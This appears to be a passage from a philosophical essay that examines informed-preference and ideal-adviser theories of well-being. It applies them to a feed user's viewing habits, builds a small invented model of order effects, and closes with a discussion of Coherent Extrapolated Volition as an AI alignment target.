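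Hausman replied that we can often identify what matters most to a person without supposing an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, that is evidence that he prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) respond in *‘On the Econ within’* by imagining Joe in front of a mirror, looking at his waistline and regretting the cake. His regret depends on what he is attending to, just as his choice in the cafeteria did. If he had been unable to afford the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. They grant that he cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and spontaneity, and in the cafeteria he has to weigh them all.

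The mirror example shows that regret in one setting can't settle the question. The example is less convincing if Joe regrets the cake almost everywhere except at the counter. That would not prove he has a latent preference for fruit, but it would be a reason to suspect that the display influenced his choice. Similarly, Ruth's regret is weak evidence against the clips if she feels it only on a tired morning, and stronger evidence if she also feels it at lunchtime, on holiday and after a good night's sleep.

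Hausman also suggested eliciting preferences in experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues answer that nobody knows which presentation is unbiased. For some pairs of options, people choose one when asked to pick between them but put a higher price on the other when asked to value each separately. Neither question is obviously the wrong one to ask. A platform that asks users to rate posts one at a time could face the same difficulty.

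Bernheim argues that his approach with Rangel needs no latent preferences. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defines welfare directly in terms of choice, without assumptions about underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify. Thoma (2020) also argues that the framework survives Sugden's criticism, provided that economists rethink why they respect choices. This seems right for the basic rule, which requires no consistent agent and leaves conflicts unresolved. However, Infante and colleagues find the basic rule "rather unhelpful" for that reason, and regard excluding suspect situations as another way of purifying the data. The criticism has some force, because the analyst needs a standard of sound reasoning to decide what to exclude. But she assumes less than a purifier does, because she need not assume that the remaining choices will agree.

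### Opportunity instead of preference

Robert Sugden would give up the search for the preferences behind people's choices. His *opportunity criterion* values people's opportunity to get whatever they want when they choose, even if it is inconsistent with what they wanted before. Welfare economists usually address their advice to a benevolent planner. In his reply to critics of his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden defends a contractarian approach, which looks for arrangements that each person could agree to, and he puts opportunity ahead of welfare. People who know that their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices.

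A designer who followed this approach would make sure that Ruth could switch autoplay off, find long articles when she wanted them, and take her account elsewhere. He would not try to decide whether she is better off with half an hour or forty clips, so he would not have to choose between her decision to set a limit and her decision to override it. The approach also gives the company no excuse for steering her towards an evening it thinks she ought to prefer.

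The approach has less to offer when a system has to rank things. If Ruth can reach the same thousand posts in any order, her opportunities are much the same whether the clip or the article comes first, yet the order has a large effect on what she watches. A binding time limit is also hard to assess, because it gives her an opportunity on Monday by removing one on Tuesday. And if the feed has destroyed her interest in articles, she can still read them, so a measure of her opportunities would not show the loss. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) also argues that the opportunity approach is limited as a substitute for judging welfare.

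Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest practice, which they call *regularisation*, for people who need a single ranking. An economist studying unemployment, for example, may need one home address for each job seeker, although some people have two homes and some have none. She assigns addresses by a workable rule without claiming to have discovered where anyone really lives. A designer could likewise give a recommender a consistent ranking for Ruth by filling the gaps in her choices as sensibly as he can. If that ranking puts half an hour above forty clips, he should defend it as his own decision, because he hasn't shown that Ruth preferred it all along.

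## What the user would want if fully informed

Infante and colleagues complained that nobody has described the error-free reasoning that would turn a person's inconsistent choices into a single ranking. Philosophers have been trying to describe something like it since the nineteenth century. They start from the fact that people often change their minds when they learn more. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) gives examples. Loeb would no longer want the drink in front of him if he learned that it was poison. He would stop wanting to see a man hanged if he learned that the man was the defence attorney, and he would be less keen to leave philosophy for lifeguarding if he knew that lifeguards earn even less. Each change looks like an improvement, and the information seems to have caused it.

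It is then natural to define a person's good as what she would want if she had all the information. Her good here means what makes her life go well for her, which may differ from what she morally ought to do. The table sets out five versions of this definition, from Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Harsanyi's *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), and Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), the first essay in his *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003).

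| Author | How the idealised person differs from the actual one | What fixes the actual person's good |
|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | She has a perfect forecast of what getting each thing would be like | What she would want with that forecast |
| Rawls | She knows the relevant facts, has considered what each plan of life would be like to carry out, and has reflected carefully | The plan she would choose as best realising her more fundamental desires |
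| Harsanyi | She has all the relevant facts, reasons with the greatest possible care, and is in the state of mind most favourable to rational choice | What she would then prefer |
| Brandt | She has repeatedly and vividly pictured the relevant available information at appropriate times | What she would still want, or would come to want |
| Railton | She has full knowledge of herself and her circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and never fails to fit means to ends | What she would want her actual self to want or seek |

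*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) quotes a passage in which Sidgwick's forecast is "emotional as well as intellectual". At eleven at night Ruth knows that she will be tired tomorrow, but the thought has no effect on her. With Sidgwick's forecast, tomorrow's tiredness would be as vivid to her as the next clip. Sidgwick had reservations about the definition because he thought that a person's calm desire for her own good has an authority that a description of hypothetical desires leaves out.

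Rawls evaluates whole plans of life, so he judges a single evening only by its part in the plan. He puts no limit on what a plan may contain. If a man reflects fully and still enjoys nothing except counting blades of grass, Rawls accepts that counting them is good for him.

Harsanyi called the preferences in his definition *true preferences*. He contrasted them with *manifest preferences*, which are those a person's behaviour shows, including those based on mistakes. Because his definition also sets a condition on the person's state of mind, it would exclude what Ruth chooses when she is exhausted. Requiring only full information might not exclude those choices.

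Brandt described a procedure for testing desires called *cognitive psychotherapy*. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, warns that the name is misleading because Brandt took only one element from real therapies. The person repeatedly pictures information relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Nobody may use prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or induced relaxation to influence the result. A desire is irrational if it would not survive this process, and rational otherwise. Brandt meant only that having a rational desire is not irrational, so someone who lacks it need not be missing anything. He proposed that philosophers could talk about what people rationally desire instead of what is good.

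### Wanting something on another's behalf

On the simplest reading of the first four definitions, whatever the idealised person would want for herself is good for the actual one. This reading fails when being informed changes what a person needs. Suppose Ruth has to vote on whether her town should close its swimming pool, and a ten-minute report would tell her what she needs to know. The report would be useful to her, even though a fully informed Ruth would have no use for it because she would already know everything in it.

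Philosophers call this kind of error the *conditional fallacy*. It means defining something by what would be true under some condition, when meeting that condition would change the thing being defined. A blog post, *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), presents Railton's definition as an attempt to avoid it. Railton asks the idealised person to set aside what she wants for herself and consider what she would want to want, or to seek, if she were back in the actual person's condition and circumstances. The informed Ruth would therefore want the actual Ruth to read the report.

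In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would know this. He would also know that the actual Lonnie doesn't much like clear liquids but would feel much better if he drank them, so he would want the actual Lonnie to drink them.

Becoming fully informed may also change a person's tastes. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an informed self who has tried many wines and now wants expensive ones for himself. He would rather his actual self didn't want them, because his actual self wouldn't enjoy them enough to justify the price. For the same reason, the informed Ruth can recommend five or six joke clips to her actual self, although she has heard every joke.

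This version, known as the *ideal-adviser* account, is the source of the second half of the definition of informed preference.

### A taste for restoration videos, examined

Suppose the feed has given Ruth a lasting taste for restoration videos. If she likes them because she wrongly thinks she is learning to repair things, all five accounts can discount the taste to the extent that it rests on that mistake. The case is harder if she believes nothing false and simply enjoys them.

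Sidgwick's forecast would then show Ruth an evening of restoration videos exactly as it would be, but the feed has already shaped her tastes, so she may well like what she sees. Harsanyi would also require her to be rested and calm, which might reduce the number of videos she wants but would not remove a taste she still has the next morning. Rawls's account might help a little more, because he thought that learning where a desire came from can change how much it matters to us, for instance when it arose from an accidental association. Ruth might learn that the feed began to show her these videos because people with similar histories watched them to the end. She might then lose interest in them, or the discovery might make no difference to her.

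Brandt's test is more definite. Each evening for some weeks, as Ruth reaches for her phone, she would picture what last night's videos were like, how she felt when she put the phone down, and how the next morning went. Brandt expected this to change some desires because people learn to want many things by association, and he thought that repeated attention to the facts could weaken an association the facts don't support. Ruth's taste for the videos may fade if she likes them mainly because they have so often coincided with the relief of getting into bed, but it will probably survive if she finds that she really does enjoy watching rust come off a vice.

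Like Brandt's test, feeds present things repeatedly, vividly and when people are receptive, but Brandt allows only information to influence what people want. A designer could try a rough version of the test by showing Ruth, before she opens the app, an accurate account of her last few evenings, though this would be far less vivid than the test ideally requires.

A desire can persist for bad reasons even when a person knows all the relevant facts. Brandt conceded that people learn some desires so firmly in early life that nothing will extinguish them, and that his definition makes these desires rational. Sennett objects that the desires of a compulsive eater who knows the danger he is in, and of an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family and his job, would then be rational too. Feeds raise the same problem, because a weak taste that Ruth got from a feed is irrational if learning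 the facts would remove it, but becomes rational if the feed conditions her thoroughly enough.

Brandt has a partial defence, because his test classifies desires one at a time and does not settle what to do. The alcoholic also wants his family back, and that desire passes the test too, so drinking can be a bad choice for him even if his desire to drink is rational in Brandt's sense. Similarly, if Ruth's taste for restoration videos passes the test, it must still be weighed against her desire for sleep. But this defence helps only when another desire that passes the test opposes the conditioned one. If the feed has also destroyed her interest in articles, there may be no opposing desire left.

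Sennett suggests sorting desires into three classes instead of two: irrational desires, which the facts would weaken; rational desires, which the facts would create or strengthen; and non-rational desires, which the facts would not affect. "Non-rational" seems a better description of a deeply conditioned taste, but it leaves open whether a system should serve such a taste.

In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper traces the difficulty to what Brandt counts as relevant. On her reading, information is relevant to a desire only if it would affect that desire. If medical articles about liver damage have no effect on someone's desire for alcoholic oblivion, they are irrelevant to it, and nobody can accuse the drinker of ignoring relevant facts. Brandt could not say instead that a desire survives because the person considers the facts and sees that the desire is reasonable, because he wanted to explain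 such value judgements in terms of surviving desires.

The opposite problem is that picturing facts vividly can destroy a harmless desire. In an example from Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), someone who vividly pictured what goes on inside people's bodies as they eat might lose the wish to dine in company, although that wish isn't irrational. Ruth might likewise stop enjoying the jokes she sends her brother if she spent weeks picturing how many takes each one needed, even though those facts would give her no reason to stop.

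Such losses matter because Brandt meant the test to guide real decisions. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses his example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. According to Brandt, the professor should ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. But suppose the therapy would cure his hatred of driving, and he is not going to have the therapy. If he takes the job, he will still hate driving when he gets to Los Angeles. An adviser of Railton's kind would allow for that, because she considers what to want for the professor as he is.

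The adviser would also treat Ruth's taste for restoration videos as a fact about Ruth. Long articles would bore Ruth at first, and an abrupt switch might only send her to another app, so the adviser might recommend fewer videos and some short reports. Taking the taste as given is more sensible than asking whether it is rational. However, the adviser starts out as Ruth and gains only knowledge and better reasoning. If the taste doesn't depend on a mistake, the adviser may share it and be glad that Ruth watches the videos.

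Railton thinks that trial and error tends to bring people's wants into line with their interests. In his example, Lonnie drinks milk when he is ill and feels worse, then happens to buy lukewarm 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and feels better the next day. After a few such trips he wants clear drinks when he is ill, though he may never know why. Railton adds that this process is less reliable when the link between an act and its results is indirect, and that the ways a culture passes on wants can also instil wants that conflict with people's interests.

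Both warnings apply to a feed. Ruth gets her reward within seconds, while the tiredness comes eight hours later and could have many other causes. The feed also keeps offering her whatever she responded to. Railton expects people to ordinarily be better judges of their own interests than third parties, and he ties this to what they learn from experience. People learn about their interests poorly from using a feed, so we have less reason to expect them to be the better judges there.

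### Why the adviser's wishes should matter to Ruth

Even if we knew what a fully informed Ruth would want for the actual Ruth, the actual Ruth could ask why she should care. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that the wishes of an ideal adviser, her fully informed self, may not. Norlin (1995) reviews the argument with the case of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To know how much this hurts them, her adviser must be able to empathise with them. The woman herself has no empathy, so she may not be moved by what an empathetic version of her would want.

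Ruth's adviser would have to know what it is like to be absorbed in a four-hour book about canals, which may take a patience that Ruth has never had. If the adviser then tells Ruth to take up canals, Ruth could reasonably answer that this is good advice for someone else.

The objection is not decisive, and Rosati allows that an informed standpoint can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made us look for one. Norlin points out that whether real people would care what their advisers wanted is an empirical question, and that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require all the information there is. An adviser who knew only what Ruth is capable of knowing would be less of a stranger to her. Brandt's version requires only available information, so by the same reasoning it should be less vulnerable to the objection.

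Rosati also objects that these accounts identify a person with her present motivations, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. Ruth's adviser would then take into account her wish to be someone who reads long articles, whatever she does at night.

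Railton designed his account with something like this worry in mind. In *Facts and Values*, another 1986 essay, he rejects any conception of a person's good that would be "intolerably alienating" to her. The connection he claims is psychological. If Ruth became vividly convinced that, knowing everything, she would not want herself to want another clip, she would presumably feel this as a point against watching it, though the feeling might not be strong enough to make her stop. Railton accepts that she would be making no logical error if she felt nothing.

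He also denies that the adviser's wishes make something good for a person. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and his situation, and the same facts explain why his informed self would want him to drink them. Lonnie doesn't need to resemble his adviser, just as a patient doesn't need to resemble her doctor. This is a good answer when the advice serves something the person already cares about, such as feeling better. It is weaker when the advice depends on tastes that only the adviser has, because we then need some other reason to think those tastes bear on the actual person's good.

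David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005), as Sobel summarises it, comes at these theories from the other side. We check a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to make the watch more accurate. Enoch thinks desires are in the same position. If a person's desires make things good for her, there seems to be no reason to improve the desires first. Philosophers who improve them anyway appear to be aiming at a good that exists independently of desire, which is what they set out to deny. If they go back to actual desires, they get the wrong answer about the glass of poison. (Enoch allows that his argument does not refute someone who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value.)

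Sobel replies that information matters even if desires are what make things good. A desire based on a false picture of an option is in a sense not a desire for that option as it is. Researchers who want to know which ice cream someone likes best vary the order of the tastings and have her cleanse her palate between them. They have no answer in mind beforehand, and only want her to respond to the real flavours. Information similarly helps people's desires respond to what they would actually be getting. Enoch returned to the argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

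Sobel's reply to the watch analogy seems to succeed, because the facts he wants the person to have are not facts about value. But it justifies idealising her only by giving her an accurate view of the option. After three years, Ruth knows well what restoration videos are like. She wants the videos as they are, so by this standard nothing is wrong with her desire. To discount the taste because a feed instilled it, we would need a different reason, such as Colburn's objection to hidden influence.

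### What the adviser could justify

Shemmer argues that Railton's definition leaves out what the adviser should aim at. The adviser knows everything about Ruth, but she might want Ruth to do whatever suits her own purposes, as a man might want his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often. We can't require the adviser to be benevolent, because benevolence means promoting Ruth's good, and that is what we are trying to define. Shemmer therefore requires that the adviser be able, at least in principle, to justify her advice to Ruth or to someone Ruth has reason to trust.

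She can do this when she knows a better means to something Ruth already wants. If a man is about to drink petrol because he thinks it is gin, his adviser can prove that it is petrol, and he already wants to live. The advice to stop watching at half past eleven is similar if Ruth wants to be awake at work.

Advice that depends on having had an experience is harder to justify. Shemmer imagines that he is in the mood for an action film, sees the new Bond film and has a terrible time. It is a good action film, but watching it makes him want something subtler. Most of us would say that his evening would have gone better if he had wanted a drama and seen one. His informed self agrees, but could not have offered him any evidence beforehand, because the Bond film was just what he was asking for. If his informed self may want only what he could justify, he could not have wanted Shemmer to want the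 drama, and so the drama was not better for Shemmer. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either the theory or our intuition about the evening. If we keep the theory, a person's good depends on the desires she has, or has good reason to acquire, given information that is in principle public.

This standard of justification is probably too high. Ruth can't inspect her adviser's experiences, but she could notice that the last twenty recommendations had turned out well. Sobel remarks that it would be odd to refuse to ask local people about restaurants because one's informed desires might be alien. A good record is public evidence of a sort, even if it doesn't show why the next recommendation will succeed. But a feed could build the same record by changing Ruth's tastes to suit what it recommends.

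Railton could also reply that the adviser never has to give advice, since facts about the man and the film determine which evening was better for him. Shemmer anticipates a similar reply. We were supposed to use the theory to find out what is good for people by asking what their informed selves would want, so we can't first decide that the drama was better and then conclude that the adviser would want it. The underlying disagreement is about whether we can say which facts about a person matter without already assuming a view of what is good for them.

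### Settling for actual desires

Some philosophers prefer not to define what is good for us by what we would want if fully informed. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* states the simplest alternative, that getting what we want is good in itself for us and not getting it is bad. The obvious objection is that people want things that harm them. For example, a thirsty walker may want to drink from a river, not knowing that the water is polluted and will make her ill.

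Defenders of actual desires have at least two answers. They can say that the drink was good for her in one respect but bad overall, because being ill frustrates many other things she wants. Or they can count only what she wants for its own sake. Sobel describes a view of Donald Hubin's on which her disappointment afterwards is a sign that she never wanted the drink for its own sake. She wanted relief from thirst and was wrong about how to get it. On this view, learning the facts about means would correct what she does without changing what she wants for its own sake.

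Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, argues that philosophers turned to informed desires for two bad reasons. They thought that desires based on false beliefs are irrelevant to a person's well-being, and that desires she lacks only because of ignorance are relevant to it. The second thought is harder to give up. In one of Sobel's examples, he has never wanted pineapple but would love it if he tried it, and it seems that eating some would benefit him.

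Eden Lin's *Why Subjectivists About Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2018) offers a way to accept this without appealing to an informed self. Lin calls the view *Same World Subjectivism* and claims, in an abstract on PhilArchive, that it accommodates both Railton's and Sobel's reasons for idealising. Roughly, whether a thing is good for someone depends on her attitude to it in the circumstances where she gets it. The pineapple is good for her because she would like it if she ate it.

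That handles the pineapple case well, but it has uncomfortable implications for feeds. If three years of recommendations lead Ruth to love restoration videos, then in the life where she gets them she likes them, so they are good for her. If her feed had led her to love astronomy instead, astronomy would be good for her. The view doesn't favour the tastes she started with. Informed-desire accounts have much the same difficulty whenever a created taste would persist once the user knew the facts.

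Even if we go by users' actual desires rather than the ones they would have if fully informed, the engagement log is not a reliable guide to what is good for them. Heathwood's *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2017) distinguishes being disposed to pursue something, which is wanting it in a merely behavioural sense, from being genuinely attracted to it, and ties well-being to genuine attraction. Suppose Ruth watches a thirtieth clip without being drawn to it, because it started and she was too tired to stop it. On this view, seeing it does her no good, but the log records it in the same way as a clip she had looked forward to all day.

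## Whether full information gives a single answer

A system could aim for what a fully informed Ruth would want only if she would want something definite. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable because no single standpoint could take in all the information it requires. This problem is separate from whether Ruth would care what her informed self wanted, since she might care a great deal and still have many informed selves who disagree.

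### Why one mind may not hold everything

In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author set out Sobel's objections and ask how much damage they do. The central argument has roughly five steps:

1. To judge how good a way of living would be for Ruth, her adviser must know what it would be like for Ruth to live it.
2. For some ways of living, no description conveys this, so the adviser has to go through the experience.
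3. Some experiences change how a person responds to others.
4. If the adviser has the experiences one after another and remembers them, the earlier ones colour the later ones, and her verdict may depend on the order.
5. If she forgets each one before the next, she has them all as Ruth would. But she needs her memories back in order to compare, and the person who then remembers may respond differently from the one who lived through each experience.

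Someone who has never watched short clips may find a four-hour book about canals restful. A fully informed adviser can't learn how restful while she remembers three years of clips, because she keeps waiting for something to happen. If she forgets the clips, she can enjoy the book as that person would, but she then has to remember both experiences to choose between them, and it is unclear how much patience she will have at that point.

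The first two steps hold only for some choices. After one bad night, for example, Ruth can rank a winter of insomnia below a winter of sound sleep. Sobel can accept this, since a definition of a person's good must also cover the choices where the steps do hold. A designer who only wants to know about Ruth's evenings may face fewer of those choices.

Having an experience can also make someone a worse judge of it, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in the comments on the post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want an adviser to treat that as a reason to give him some. He wants the adviser to judge future experiences by a person's current values rather than adopt the impulses those experiences would produce. This approach helps Ruth less, because her current values may include tastes that the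 feed gave her.

The third step is hard to deny in some cases, since someone who has seen a film can't see it for the first time again. But many effects of one experience on another are small or fade, as the taste of one ice cream fades before someone eats the next.

One worry about the last step is that suddenly recalling a life is unlike living it, so the adviser might misjudge what she recalls. Another is that the process might drive her mad. Insisting on a sane adviser may not help, because anyone similar enough to Ruth to speak for her might break down. Madness seems unlikely, though, when the choice is between a few ways of spending an evening. The worry about recall is more serious, but it shows only that the comparison can go wrong. Someone who has moved from a city to a village judges the city with a villager's tastes, but we would still take seriously her opinion of which suited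 her better.

### Clips first or books first

A small invented model shows how order could matter. Ruth's adviser learns about two kinds of evening by trying each for a month. Let *w* be the weight she gives to being absorbed in something, and 1 − *w* the weight she gives to quick amusement. An evening with a book is worth 10*w* to her and an evening of clips is worth 10(1 − *w*), so she prefers the book if *w* is above 0.5. A month of books moves *w* a fraction *a* of the way towards 1, and a month of clips moves it the same fraction of the way towards 0. If she starts at *w*₀, she finishes at

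*clips, then books:* (1 − *a*)²*w*₀ + *a*

*books, then clips:* (1 − *a*)²*w*₀ + *a*(1 − *a*)

Suppose the starting weights are 0.8 for Ruth as she was before joining the app and 0.2 for Ruth after three years on it.

| Fraction *a* | Starting weight | Clips, then books | Books, then clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.55, prefers books | 0.30, prefers clips |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.70, prefers books | 0.45, prefers clips |
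| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.26, prefers clips | 0.25, prefers clips |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.75, prefers books | 0.74, prefers books |

In every row, the adviser has had the same two months of experience by the end, whichever month came first. She prefers whatever she tried last if experience changes her a lot, and keeps her starting preference if it changes her little. It is hard to avoid both problems because changing the order shifts her final weight by *a*², while a fraction (1 − *a*)² of any difference in starting weight remains. Reducing one influence therefore increases the other.

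A starting point shaped by a feed can therefore still affect what a fully informed adviser recommends. In the third row, the adviser has tried both kinds of evening and has no false beliefs, but she still recommends clips because Ruth was used to them.

With enough experience, the adviser's starting weight stops mattering, but her recommendation then depends on the schedule someone chose for her. If she alternates the two months for years with *a* at 0.1, her weight settles at about 0.53 after each month of books and 0.47 after each month of clips. She is then close to indifferent, and the most recent month still decides what she recommends. If she instead has two months of clips for every month of books, her weight settles between 0.30 and 0.37 and she always recommends clips.

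Erasing her memory between the months removes the effect of order, because each month begins from the same weight. But when her memories return, she needs some weight to compare the two months. If she goes back to the weight she started with, the feed's influence is greater than in any row of the table.

The model leaves out the facts she learns along the way, which need not depend on the order. For example, she may notice that she sleeps better after reading. If that adds 6 to the value of an evening with a book, she prefers books whenever *w* is above 0.2, which covers all eight results in the table. Sobel's argument is therefore a much bigger problem for close comparisons than for lopsided ones.

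### The personality that receives the information

Rosati has a deeper objection to the idea of a neutral adviser. As Norlin explains it, choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy because a person's tastes will be the same whichever she eats. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is different, because it means deciding which sensibilities to develop. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

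In the model, this would be an adviser with no weight *w*. She would know exactly what both months were like but have no way to choose between them. If we give her a weight so that she can choose, we have to say whose it is.

Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to difficulties, not that she is impossible. People sometimes become kinder and still remember clearly how little they used to notice. They know both ways of living, even though they aren't neutral between them.

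Velleman raised a related problem for Brandt's definition. Nobody can know everything, so we would have to alter a person's mind to make her fully informed, and there may be many ways to do it. We could give Ruth a better memory or a longer attention span, and the two versions of Ruth might want different things for her. Loeb thinks a person's informed counterpart would differ from her so much that it is hard to see how the counterpart's motives, even those on her behalf, could bear on her good. If so, we can't choose between the alterations just by asking which preserves more of Ruth, because all of them may preserve too little.

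Even if there were only one way to inform a person, Ruth at thirty and Ruth at seventy might give different advice when fully informed, because people change over time. This is Sobel's "too many voices" objection. Giving one Ruth the final say seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh one Ruth's strong wish against another's. They might all agree, but someone would have to show that they do.

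The advice can also depend on what Ruth does with it. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and will prefer being married if she stays single. She has the relevant information, but because each choice will make her favour the other, her preferences provide no stable standard for deciding which is better.

### Asking for less

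One reply is to require less information, since Norlin noted that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that demand all of it. For Ruth's evenings, we might include how long she watches, how she sleeps and what she remembers the next day, and leave out more exotic experiences, such as what it is like to be a monk. But even ordinary information, from two months of trying different evenings, was enough to produce an order effect in the model.

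Limiting the information to what the science of a person's day can tell her also needs a justification. Loeb objects that this limit makes her good depend on that science, which is implausible. If late-night screens had harmed Ruth's sleep before anyone discovered the effect, they would already have been bad for her. A designer who wants advice he can use today has less reason to worry about this than a philosopher defining what is good for her.

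Another reply is to accept a partial ranking. One evening would count as better for Ruth than another only if every reasonable way of informing her led her to prefer it, and otherwise the two would be left unranked. Bernheim and Rangel's rule does something similar with actual choices. Watching until two in the morning would probably come last whatever Ruth learned first, while books and clips might remain unranked. I find this reply the most convincing because a person's good may be indefinite in places, and a definition that always gave an exact answer would then be wrong. Its drawback is that someone has to decide which ways of informing her are reasonable.

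Comparing evenings two at a time may also help, because the adviser then does not have to keep a whole catalogue of lives in mind. She might be unable to rank a short news report against a mixed half-hour, or the mixed half-hour against forty clips, yet clearly prefer the news report to the forty clips. If a win earns two points and a tie earns one, the news report gets 3, the mixed half-hour 2 and the forty clips 1, which gives a usable order despite the ties.

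Comparing options in pairs doesn't remove order effects, since the model had only two options to begin with. The adviser could try each pair in both orders and record a tie if her answers differed. This would reveal order effects as gaps in the ranking, but it would not detect the influence of a starting point that affected both orders equally.

### Fumagalli's defence

In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) argues in detail for a lower standard. He distinguishes the preferences people happen to have from the *informed preferences* they can form with accurate information and careful judgement. *Ideal preferences* are those they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. His informed preferences are closer to considered preferences than to the wishes of Ruth's all-knowing adviser, and they can be incompletely informed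 and partly inconsistent. He claims that satisfying them is part of what makes a person's life go well, and answers five objections.

| Objection | Fumagalli's reply |
|---|---|
| People have no rational agent inside them with consistent preferences. | We can state how informed and consistent a preference must be without supposing that such an agent exists. |
| Economists can't reconstruct informed preferences, because conflicting reconstructions fit the same evidence. | Most people's choices are consistent enough to work from, other evidence can help, and a range of answers is often enough. |
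| Wanting something doesn't make it good for you, however well informed you are. | Many cases are uncontroversial, and rival theories have disputed cases too. |
| Economists use "preference" in several conflicting senses. | Different senses suit different purposes, and the requirements of information and consistency narrow the choice. |
| Welfare depends on deeper attitudes, such as basic desires. | Economists can refine preference-based theories to allow for this, and theories based on desires face similar problems. |

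His first reply relies on Bernheim and Rangel's approach. It is a fair but limited answer to Infante and colleagues, because that approach leaves many conflicts unresolved.

His second reply is the most practical. If a few of a person's choices are circular, an economist can work from their other, consistent choices. People are also often willing to revise circular choices once they are shown them. Eye-tracking can reveal whether someone noticed an option, and factual questions can test whether they understood it. Where a person's choices still vary, the economist can report bounds. Suppose Ruth would pay between $3 and $8 a month for a news app, depending on how the shop displays it. She is better off buying it at $2 and worse off buying it at $10, but there is no answer for $5.

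The third reply is weaker. Rival theories also have disputed cases, but that doesn't show that satisfying an informed preference is what makes something good for a person. Fumagalli also considers the more modest view that preferences are only evidence of welfare, and objects that we need some theory of welfare to know when the evidence is reliable. That is a difficulty in disputed cases, but a designer who knows only that sleep is usually good for people can tell that Ruth's viewing at two in the morning is poor evidence of her welfare.

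Fumagalli treats the criticisms made by Sobel, Rosati and Loeb as aimed at ideal preferences, and sets them aside without trying to refute them. He himself calls the ideal version of the theory untenable. The most careful recent defence of informed preferences therefore does not rely on a fully informed adviser.

Lowering the standard doesn't remove every conflict either. After her two months, Ruth has accurate information and a consistent ranking whichever month came first, so both rankings could meet Fumagalli's conditions. He argues that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to make people better off than satisfying ill-informed and inconsistent ones. That seems right, but it gives no reason to favour one well-informed ranking over another. He could accept a range here too. The feed is a harder problem for him. He lists adaptation among the reasons to doubt actual preferences,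 but a feed can create a taste for clips that is both consistent and well informed.

### Acting only where wishes agree

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes an objective for an AI far more capable than humans. The AI should act on roughly what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were and had developed further together, but only where these extrapolated wishes converge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, while people might never agree on the best pizza toppings.

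The AI would start with a model that predicts a person's decisions. It would separate what she ultimately wants from what she believes, replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. If she reaches for a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water, the corrected model predicts that she would choose water. If Ruth thinks she has been watching for fifteen minutes when it has been fifty, the corrected model might predict that she would stop. Yudkowsky accepts that human decisions are messy and that getting a coherent set of wishes from such a model would be hard.

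Yudkowsky considered the 2004 text obsolete almost as soon as he published it. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he thought it had confused a procedure for choosing an AI's goals with a description of a good world to live in. The proposal's main problems, according to the wiki, include the possibility that human values don't converge.

Sobel's objections matter here because extrapolating humanity's wishes may first require extrapolating each person's. But crazy88 and their co-author point out that Yudkowsky wants a way for an AI to find out what is good for someone, not a definition of it. Such a method can be useful even if it sometimes errs or gives no answer.

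They suggest a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of Ruth, starting at different times in her life and following different paths. Some of them would vote and make trades. Those who wanted clips might give up most evenings in return for Fridays. Nobody has to live several lives and forget them, so the objections about amnesia no longer apply, and the votes combine the many voices.

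A parliament leaves some of the difficulty in place, because no member has had every experience and each may misjudge the lives she hasn't led. One commenter asks why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when few people accept that voting settles how to weigh one person's welfare against another's. Detailed simulations might also be people to whom we have obligations.

Yudkowsky calls the parliament the best model so far for dealing with many voices. He is more cautious about the problem of order, and says that judging experiences by current values mostly turns the problem into one of working out what those values are.

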